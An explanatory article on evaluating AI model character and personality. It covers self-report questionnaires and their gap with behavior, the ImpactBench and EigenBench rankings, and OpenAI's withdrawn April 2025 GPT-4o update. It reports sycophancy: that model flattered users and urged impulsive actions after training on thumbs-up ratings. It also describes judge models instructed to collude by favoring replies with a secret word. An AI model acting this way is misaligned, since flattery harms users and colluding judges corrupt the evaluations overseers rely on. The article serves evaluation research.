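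Early results for language models were discouraging. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave 12 open models questionnaires on self-control and the *Big Five*, the personality traits psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models' answers formed coherent profiles but did not predict their choices in behavioral tasks. This may be because traits found in people do not describe how chatbots differ.

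In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras tested whether models' self-reports fail to match their behavior because the questionnaires use traits borrowed from humans. He wrote items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so any remaining mismatch would have to have another cause.

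### Five factors from 240 statements

Contreras wrote 300 items about 12 kinds of behavior, including flattery, hedging and apologizing. For 240 of them, each model rated how well a statement described it, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation, and Contreras averaged the 30 answers.

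He then used *factor analysis*, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose the models that agree most with a statement about adding disclaimers also agree most with one about offering further help, but answers about refusing requests follow a different pattern. Factor analysis would put the first two statements on one factor and the third on another. Each item has a *loading* on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, which measures how closely its answers follow that factor. Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on all the others, ignoring the sign.

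The software does not name the factors, so the researcher has to name them by reading the items. Contreras also chose the number of factors. A standard method gave 19, but many were small and hard to interpret, and he settled on five.

| Factor | Items | Cronbach's alpha | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | Adapts to the user and engages |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | Stays within the request and withholds judgment |
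| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers |

All five alphas, calculated with the items as raters, are very high. The factors were also nearly the same when Contreras analyzed the first and last 15 runs separately. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so this doesn't show that other models would produce the same factors. When he left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably.

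A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing with statements could also produce high alphas, because all the items in a factor are scored in the same direction in the published list. For example, agreeing with any boldness item raises a model's boldness score, even though one item describes stating things plainly without qualifications and another describes adding reminders that situations differ. All 29 responsiveness items are reverse-scored, so a model raises its score by rejecting "I treat user instructions as a starting point" and also by rejecting a statement that it follows instructions exactly.

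Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may inflate the alphas. Part of what looks like a trait may therefore be a style of answering questionnaires. The habit can't fully explain the alphas, because all five scores would then be closely related, and several are almost unrelated.

### Self-report compared with 2,500 replies

Contreras measured behavior with 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor. In one deference prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in a guardedness prompt, the user asks for a thriller scene where the hero gets a fake driver's license. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

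Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the replies, but none scored models from its own company. A group of 151 people recruited online gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies. People and judges rated replies on the same five statements, one per factor. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

The table shows how strongly the three kinds of score correlated across the 25 models.

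| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and LLM judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely predicted the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Across traits, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation for a single trait is much less certain, with an interval that typically extends about 0.4 in either direction.

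Some of the mismatch may come from how self-reports and human ratings were compared. The guardedness scale includes items about sounding functional instead of personable, whereas raters judged only whether a reply held back. Most prompts, such as one asking how crocodiles differ from alligators, also gave models no reason to be cautious. On the four guardedness prompts alone, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.35, compared with −0.14 across all prompts. With so few ratings per model, the interval is too wide (−0.05 to 0.62) to show that self-report works, but the result weakens the case that models' answers about caution are uninformative.

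### Agreement about a reply and about a model

Human raters agreed only modestly about individual replies. The first column of figures below is the reliability of a reply's average rating, which usually comes from about three people. The second is the reliability of a model's average, which typically combines 37 ratings of different replies. Contreras estimated the second by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and applying the Spearman-Brown formula.

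| Trait | Average for one reply | Average for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Averaging over many replies and raters made the scores for four of the traits more reliable. It also raised agreement between human raters and LLM judges. On the 300 replies that both scored, their correlation for guardedness was 0.60 for single replies and 0.78 for models' average scores. For deference, it rose from 0.14 to 0.38.

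For verbosity, by contrast, reliability was higher for replies (first column) than for models (second column), because reliability depends on how much the rated items differ. Some prompts probably led every model to add far more extra information than other prompts did, which made wordy replies easy to tell from brief ones. Those differences between prompts don't show which model is wordier, so an evaluator who wants to compare models should report reliability for models, even when the figure for replies is higher.

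Reliability also depends on the number of ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.62 from 37 ratings corresponds to only about 0.04 for one rating of one reply. A single cautious answer is therefore very weak evidence that a model is cautious in general.

### Correction for attenuation

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published the *correction for attenuation*, which estimates what the correlation between two scores would be if neither contained random error:

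corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

For verbosity, Contreras used a reliability of 0.99 for self-report and 0.31 for the human ratings. The square root of their product, 0.56, is the highest correlation that even a perfect questionnaire could be expected to reach with such noisy ratings. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71.

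| Trait | Observed | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Noise in the human ratings therefore does not explain why self-report failed on the other four traits. Guardedness is the clearest case because it has the highest ceiling but a slightly negative correlation.

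The correction increases both the correlation and its uncertainty. For verbosity, the observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. This calculation still assumes that the reliability is exactly 0.31.

The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Self-report's reliability of 0.99 means that models give nearly the same answers when they see the same statements again, but they might not give matching answers to different questions about the same behavior. Contreras compared scores from the 240 statements with scores from the 60 situations on each of the 12 kinds of behavior, and the average correlation across models was −0.07. If an equally good questionnaire can rank the models in an unrelated order, 0.99 greatly overstates how reliable self-report is.

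### The exception for verbosity

Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the models' replies, even though Contreras suggests that verbosity may be easier to report because it is easy to observe. The self-reports correlated more strongly (0.35) with how often the models offered further help.

GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, accounts for much of the 0.40 correlation between self-rated and human-rated verbosity. It rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than average, and people also rated it the least verbose. The scores Contreras publishes for each model give a correlation of 0.35 with GPT-5.4 Nano and about 0.11 without it. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. He also found a positive correlation within 13 of the 20 prompts, but GPT-5.4 Nano answered all 20, so this check doesn't rule out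 its influence.

LLM judges seem to score verbosity by length. Their verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Contreras concludes that people give length only moderate weight, but correcting for the low reliability of the human scores raises their correlation from 0.44 to 0.79. People may therefore rely on length almost as much as the judges do, but their ratings are noisier.

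### When self-report and LLM judges agree

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' scores and at 0.18 with human raters' scores. An evaluator who had validated the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked fairly well. Two automated measures can agree with each other while both fail to capture part of what people see. This is also a concern for public character rankings that use LLM judges.

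The correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for word count, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features do not explain the link. He suggests that training may have shaped both the judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions around the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Differences in capability could also contribute. A model scores high on responsiveness by rejecting statements, and more capable models might both reject more of them and write replies that the judges prefer.

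The evidence for a real difference between LLM judges and people is weak. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but Contreras did not correct for the number of traits he could have tested, and the gap would not be significant after such a correction. Part of the gap also comes from noise in the human ratings, since correcting for that noise raises 0.18 to 0.26.

A single shared quality could also lie behind all three measures. Let a, b and c be the correlations of that quality with self-report, the judges' scores and the human ratings. If nothing else connects the measures, then

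- self-report and people correlate at a × c
- self-report and judges correlate at a × b
- people and judges correlate at b × c

Multiplying the last two gives a × c × b². Because b² cannot exceed 1, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least as large as this product. The product is 0.32 with unrounded figures, and the observed correlation is 0.18. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07, so with 25 models a single shared quality remains possible.

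An earlier version of the paper ruled out this possibility, but it had scored some items in the wrong direction. In the corrected version, self-reported and human-rated guardedness are also no longer positively correlated. The judges' responsiveness scores for each model in the appendix still don't match the main results, correlating at about 0.24 with self-report and 0.10 with the human ratings instead of 0.53 and 0.59. The responsiveness finding is therefore best treated as a reason to check LLM judges against people, not as an established bias.

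### The case for human personality tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that questionnaires written for people can work on language models. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each item came with a short biography for the model to adopt, such as an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. They used 50 biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations.

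For GPT-4o, matching traits on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, well above the correlations between different traits. But among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the average correlation for matching traits was close to zero. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to some models under specific prompting.

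These results do not contradict Contreras's, because the correlations compare different things. Contreras compared models with each other to see whether those that describe themselves as more guarded also behave that way. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the 1,250 combinations within one model, so a high correlation means that a biography which makes GPT-4o sound outgoing on one questionnaire does the same on the other.

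The biographies also create much of the variation that a high reliability score depends on. When Contreras repeated his items without biographies, alpha across the 30 runs of a single model was usually close to zero, because the runs differed by little more than noise.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared personality scores with 11 other measures, checking, for example, whether high agreeableness scores went with low aggression scores. They did in the larger models, but the other measures were questionnaires too, so this test covers only questionnaire answers. To study behavior, the researchers used prompts that told a model how extraverted or agreeable to be. Questionnaire scores followed these instructions closely in 11 of 12 models, and the instructions also changed the social media posts that models wrote. A company could use a questionnaire to check whether a model has understood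 a requested personality, but it would still need to examine the model's replies to find out how the model behaves by default.

Serapio-García warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

### Changes in wording, order and language

Models' self-reports are stable when the questions stay exactly the same. The models in Contreras's study kept almost the same ranking from one half of the runs to the other. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 Mainz University report on a study in German, describes fairly stable profiles when researchers questioned seven models ten times each. Ten people and six chatbots then judged the models' personalities from texts in which the models described themselves, so the judgments don't show whether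 the profiles matched behavior.

Small changes to the questions can matter much more. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the answer options on the same 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and 62% of answers changed. Paraphrasing the questions changed 23%. These figures are averages over eight models, mostly small ones that are now old. On their own test, which asks what to do in a concrete situation, changing the option order still changed 34% of answers. Translation can also shift scores, by 5% to 20% in research that Contreras cites.

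*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues) asked models the same questions in 250 different orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a typical question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the questions for language models did not make the answers more stable, which fits Contreras's finding that choosing better questions does not fix self-report.

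But the 0.3 overstates how unstable a trait score is. Each Big Five score on this questionnaire is the average of answers to about nine questions, and if the shifts in those answers were independent, the score would vary by only about 0.1. Question order also matters only when earlier questions remain in the conversation. Contreras avoided this problem by asking each question separately, as did Serapio-García and colleagues. The effects of wording and option order are harder to avoid, so an evaluator should vary both and count the resulting differences as error.

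### Asking about one specific behavior

Broad traits predict single behaviors poorly in people as well, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions to do something specific predict behavior better, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behavior it was going to test. For instance, before a card game with risky choices, a model rated how carefully it intended to turn over cards.

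When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these specific answers correlated with behavior at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. These correlations, like those of Serapio-García and colleagues, describe how a single model varies as its settings and instructions change, so they do not show that a questionnaire can rank different models.

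A fourth task measured implicit bias through word associations. The correlation was −0.59, so a model's answers were more stereotyped in the settings where it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

The answers may also influence the behavior they are supposed to predict, because they are still in the model's context during the task. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a separate conversation. The relationship between answers and behavior held for implicit bias and partly for honesty, but collapsed for sycophancy. Assigning the model a detailed persona made its self-report more consistent between conversations but did not make its behavior match. Users' conversations with a chatbot don't include the questionnaire, so the results from separate conversations are the ones that apply to them.

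*Your LLM, Your Style* builds each model's profile from its behavior in a wide range of situations instead of from self-report. It uses established human traits only to choose those situations. The evaluator again has to collect replies and decide who should score them.

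## Public rankings of AI character

Self-report questionnaires predict models' behavior poorly, so public rankings of AI character score what models do. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests for specific behaviors, such as flattery, in simulated conversations. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge one another's replies against a written description of a value such as kindness. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) has a model choose one of two traits to express without saying which, and a judge then infers its choice.

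| Design | Evidence | Judge | Outside check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Whether a behavior occurs in a conversation | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 experts | Share of conversations passed |
| EigenBench | Which of two replies fits a value better | The ranked models | Seven people, and science questions with known answers | Elo, relative to other models |
| Trait choice | Which of two traits a reply expresses | GLM 4.5 Air | Models trained to have a known persona | Elo, relative to the model's other traits |

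### 809 behaviors in simulated conversations

ImpactBench consists of 809 yes-or-no metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. A model passes one of the 460 positive metrics if it shows a desirable behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning. It passes one of the 349 negative metrics if it avoids an undesirable behavior, such as calling the user by a pet name. Each metric has three situations, and each situation has a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns with each of ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

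The simulated user tries to make the model fail. For example, a learner asks the model to choose between two courses for her, and at a planned point she stresses that enrollment is about to close. These planned points make the conversations more comparable. Repeated conversations gave different results on 6.1% of the checks for whether they had covered the scenario's objectives, compared with 18.9% when there were no planned points. Because the simulated user applies pressure, the pass rates do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use.

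GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then classifies each conversation by whether the behavior occurred. Its instructions define the behavior without labeling it good or bad. Overall, the ten models passed 68.7% of the tests on positive metrics and 53.1% of those on negative ones.

To check the judge's reliability, the researchers had Luna judge 240 conversations three times each. All three verdicts agreed in 82.5% of cases, and kappa, in a version for more than two sets of labels, was 0.73. Kappa was higher for negative metrics (0.82) than for positive ones (0.65).

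These repeats cannot detect a consistent bias, which matters because Luna, the judge, is also one of the ranked models. It came second on both kinds of metric, behind another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. LLM judges can favor models from their own family, although a yes-or-no question about one behavior depends less on the judge's taste than a choice between two replies does. A judge from a company with no model in the ranking could rescore a sample to test for this bias.

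The outside experts reviewed 18 of the 809 metrics. Their majority verdict matched Luna's in 83.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.667). But a majority verdict requires several reviewers per conversation, and only four metrics, with nine conversations each, had four or five reviewers. If the 83.3% comes from these 36 conversations, Luna matched the experts on 30 of them, and the 95% interval is about 68% to 92%.

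The experts often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha on the four metrics ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, and agreement was lowest on whether the model had guided the user's learning instead of doing the work. Luna can match the majority of a divided panel, so the 83.3% is not evidence that experts agree on what good teaching looks like. The experts considered the sample conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

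All ten models failed all 420 conversations on seven negative metrics about intruding on a user's planning. This looks more like a fault in the test than in the models, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric before attributing the failures to the models. Whatever the cause, these metrics can't help rank the models because every model got the same result.

### Weighting and the user's age

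The ranking on negative metrics depends on whether every conversation or every benchmark counts equally. The table shows the top five models.

| Model | Equal conversations | Equal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

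Two sources, a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply more than half of the negative metrics. Weighting benchmarks equally reduces each source's influence to 4%, but it also gives a benchmark with one negative metric as much influence as the Stanford taxonomy, which has 109, so neither weighting is neutral.

The ranking on positive metrics was the same under both weightings. But Terra led Luna by only 0.2 percentage points on those metrics, and leaving out either the Stanford taxonomy or KORA reverses their order.

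ImpactBench's public "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model an overall grade, although MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says the project imposes no single weighting and names no best model. Luna gets a B− (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69). These scores match a simple average over all conversations, which is itself a weighting. If all benchmarks counted equally, and positive and negative metrics each made up half the score, both models would get 0.654.

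In an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that ranks also shifted with the user's age. Changing the age also changes the persona and the planned pressure, so the test itself is different. The learner choosing a course might be in secondary school in one test and in adult education in the other, and a model may handle one setting better.

On average, the models avoided undesirable behavior 2.7 points more often with teenagers than with adults, but they did much worse with teenagers on some positive metrics. They suggested small steps for the user to try alone 26.7 points less often, and gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 points less often. Both of these gaps compare 30 conversations per age group, so the 26.7-point gap is a difference of eight conversations. Each model had only three conversations per metric and age group, too few to tell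 which models treat teenagers differently on any one behavior.

### How EigenBench weights its judges

EigenBench ranks models by having them judge one another, with no outside judge. They judge against a *constitution*, which here means a written list of criteria for a value. The method has five steps.

1. **Replies.** Two models answer the same question, usually one from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They do not know the criteria, or that anyone will judge them.
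2. **Judgments.** A judge from the same group of models reads the constitution, comments on each reply and picks the one that fits better, or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.
3. **Trust.** An extended Bradley-Terry model, which allows for ties and for differences in taste between judges, estimates how likely each judge is to pick each model's reply as the best of all. This probability is the judge's trust in that model.
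4. **Weighting.** A model's score is the average trust it receives from all the judges, with each judge weighted by its own score.
5. **Conversion.** The scores become Elo ratings, where 1500 means an equal share of the total.

In the fourth step, the scores depend on the weights, which are the scores themselves. The method therefore starts with equal weights, calculates the scores, uses those as the new weights, and repeats until the scores stop changing. The final scores are an eigenvector of the table of trust, which gives the method its name.

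In this invented example, three models judge one another's kindness.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Final score | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Elo | 1540 | 1523 | 1411 |

With equal weights, B comes first because C strongly prefers it. In the next round, A's score is 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.42, and B's falls to 0.38. Another round leaves the scores unchanged. A overtakes B because A and B both favor A, and C's opposing preference counts for less now that all three judges, including C itself, have rarely chosen C's replies.

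The weights differed by a similar amount in one of EigenBench's real rankings. Eight models had Elo ratings for kindness between 1435 and 1551, so the top model's judgments counted about twice as much as the bottom model's.

### Are kinder models better judges of kindness?

The weighting makes sense only if a model that fits the constitution better also judges that fit better. Chang and colleagues think this probably holds for kindness but may not for plain speaking. A long-winded model may still recognize a plain answer. Similarly, raters in Amabile's technique don't have to be creative.

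Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models chose between one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the models' true accuracy, so a consensus of models can recover a real order. But a model that knows the answer to a physics question can both give it and recognize it, and the same may not be true of tact. The test also doesn't show that the weighting helped, because the highest weight was only about 1.6 times the lowest and equal weights would probably have produced much the same ranking.

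A more direct test would have people rate the models' kindness and judge the same pairs of replies that the models judge. If the premise is right, the models that people rate as kinder should agree with people's judgments more often.

Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, some of whom co-wrote the paper. They measured the distance between two judges' trust in the eight models on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, and they conclude that models approximate people about as well as people approximate one another.

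However, the published formula for people also counts each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without these zeros, the average distance between two people rises to 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to one another. People's results are noisier because each person made only about 400 comparisons, compared with several thousand per model, so the smaller distance doesn't make the models better judges.

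### When most of the judges share a fault

The same three-model table could describe a group in which A and B mistake fawning for kindness and only C distinguishes them. The weighting would still move A, which fawns more than B, into first place. When most models share a fault, they rate one another highly, which increases their weight and reduces the influence of any model that detects the fault.

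Chang and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this. They added as many as five copies of a model, each instructed to use a secret word and to prefer replies containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as more were added, even though they did not always follow the instructions. The three ordinary models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. A shared preference for fawning is much harder to detect than a secret word, which an evaluator could find by searching the replies.

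ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard that uses EigenBench's approach, warns that preferences shared by all its judges still appear as truth. According to its description, judges also gain weight by agreeing with the overall ranking, so a lone model that is right has even less influence. One safeguard, which Chang and colleagues describe, is to reserve a fixed share of the weight for human judges. The models cannot then reduce that share, although the ranking will partly reflect the tastes of the people chosen.

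### Choosing one of two traits

EigenBench needs a constitution for each value, whereas the trait-choice method can cover about 150 traits at once. Maiya and colleagues developed it to see how training had changed a model's character. They prompt the model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without naming it. The model answers an ordinary user message, and the language model GLM 4.5 Air infers the trait from the reply. The researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 such choices. They call the result a *revealed preference* because it is based on the model's behavior rather than its self-reports.

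The method can detect a known change in character. Maiya and colleagues trained three small models on the same set of personas, such as sarcastic or loving. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. EigenBench also detected a known change, scoring a Llama model trained to be loving at 1573 for that value and the original model at 1426.

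*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the method to nine models from different developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model made 10,256 choices among 144 traits. The models generally chose to be structured, methodical and analytical, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.76. Their rankings differed most on traits in the middle, such as poetic and playful. GPT-4o, an older model, ranked poetic 29th, while GPT-5.1 ranked it 124th.

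The disagreement over traits in the middle of the ranking is partly a result of how averages work. A trait can have an average rank near the top only if nearly every model ranks it highly, but a middling average can come either from models all ranking it in the middle or from some ranking it first and others last.

A rating of ordinary replies measures how much of a trait a model shows, while a trait choice measures which of two traits it favors when it could express either. A model may rarely sound poetic because users rarely ask for poetry, yet choose "poetic" whenever the alternative is "blunt". A model may also reject the label "sycophantic" but still flatter users. All the models that Krishna and colleagues tested ranked "sycophantic" among their 15 least preferred traits, but the models in ImpactBench avoided excessive flattery in only 36.7% of conversations. The two studies used different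 models and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The scores also cannot show which of two models is more playful. Every win for one trait is a loss for another, so the average score across traits is the same for every model. If "playful" ranks 20th among one model's traits and 40th among another's, the second model may still write more playful replies.

The judge could make the models look more alike than they are. If GLM 4.5 Air labels most chatbot prose "structured", that trait will often win no matter which trait the model chose. Evaluators could check this by telling a model which trait to express and counting how often the judge identifies it. Maiya and colleagues also tried telling models to choose at random. Any trait that still wins consistently under that instruction may simply be easier to express or recognize.

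### What a score of 100 can mean

A leaderboard could set its scale so that the best model tested gets 100 and the worst gets 0:

score = 100 × (model's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

Three hypothetical models have average warmth ratings of 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5. The table shows their scores before and after a fourth model joins the ranking.

| Average rating | Three models | Four models |
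|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 4.3 | 100 | 25 |
| 4.9 | – | 100 |

The third model's score drops from 100 to 25 even though the model hasn't changed. A score of 100 means only that no other tested model did better. Three cold models with ratings of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 would have received the same scores of 0, 50 and 100. The scale can also magnify noise, since a standard error of 0.1 points in each average becomes 50 points on the three-model scale.

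On a different scale, 100 might mark the average model, as it marks the average person on an IQ test. Readers therefore need the formula, the list of models and the original ratings to interpret a score.

Fixed reference models make a relative scale more stable. ValueArena sets the average rating of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1500 for every trait. But a model rated 1500 for both goodness and sarcasm is not necessarily as sarcastic as it is good, because the reference models may be very good and hardly sarcastic.

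When the rated models are also the judges, adding new models can change the existing ratings even if their average is held constant. Chang and colleagues added two Claude models to a group of four and kept the original four's average fixed. Grok 4's kindness rating still fell from 1501 to 1478, partly because the new models' judgments were now included. ImpactBench scores each model independently of the others, but its pass rates depend on how much pressure the simulated user applies.

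### Good character and style

A ranking of character depends on which values it measures. EigenBench ranked a different model first for each of its three constitutions: Gemini 2.5 Pro for universal kindness, Grok 4 for conservatism and Kimi K2 for deep ecology, which values nature for its own sake. Kimi K2 ranked last for conservatism.

The exact wording of a constitution mattered much less. Five models each wrote a conservatism constitution from the same ten principles, and the standard deviation of a model's rating across the five versions was at most 16 points. The choice of questions had a larger effect. On kindness, Grok 4 rose from fourth of five models to second when the questions came from people's conversations with chatbots instead of Reddit.

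Chang and colleagues also gave five models five personas, including an empathetic one and a corporate one. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 21% of the variance in kindness scores. The rest came from the personas, including their different effects on different models. A ranking of models tested without special instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave in a product whose developer adds instructions.

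Krishna and colleagues found that models differ mainly in style, or how they sound. Good character also includes what a model does when something is at stake, such as admitting a mistake or telling a user an unwelcome truth. A playful model and a methodical one could be equally honest, so ranking models by traits of style would not show which has the better character.

Even a standard meant to measure character can end up measuring style. Under EigenBench's kindness constitution, judges should favor the reply that seems to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern". But judges see only the words, so they may reward whichever reply sounds more sincere.

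People also disagree about what good character requires. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer in another city and then demanded a definite answer. Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this reply as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. Ben, who wanted the chatbot to give its opinion of the presentation, might consider the reply the honest answer to a direct question.

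A written standard does not remove such disagreement. Chang and colleagues had one model judge kindness while playing 20 historical figures, and it interpreted the same constitution differently as secular figures than as religious ones.

ImpactBench lets readers examine each metric and focus on the areas they care about. Someone who thinks a chatbot should answer when a user insists can ignore the metrics that penalize it for doing so. To give models credit for answering, they would have to propose a new metric. MIT Media Lab invites proposals that can be justified with evidence or established expertise.

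## User ratings and the April 2025 update of GPT-4o

ImpactBench and EigenBench rely on LLM judges, but a company with a popular chatbot can also ask its users. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users. Users in a trial before the release had liked the update. OpenAI withdrew it within days and described its mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

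### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

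| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought its behavior felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

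The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Three separate failures

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. High scores for other qualities could not show whether the model was sycophantic, just as general knowledge tests did not reveal the errors of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process.

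Thumbs ratings were a different problem, because they affected both the training and the trial. The update had been trained to earn better ratings, which OpenAI lists among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, a model that learned to flatter will also do well in the trial, so the good trial result was weak evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

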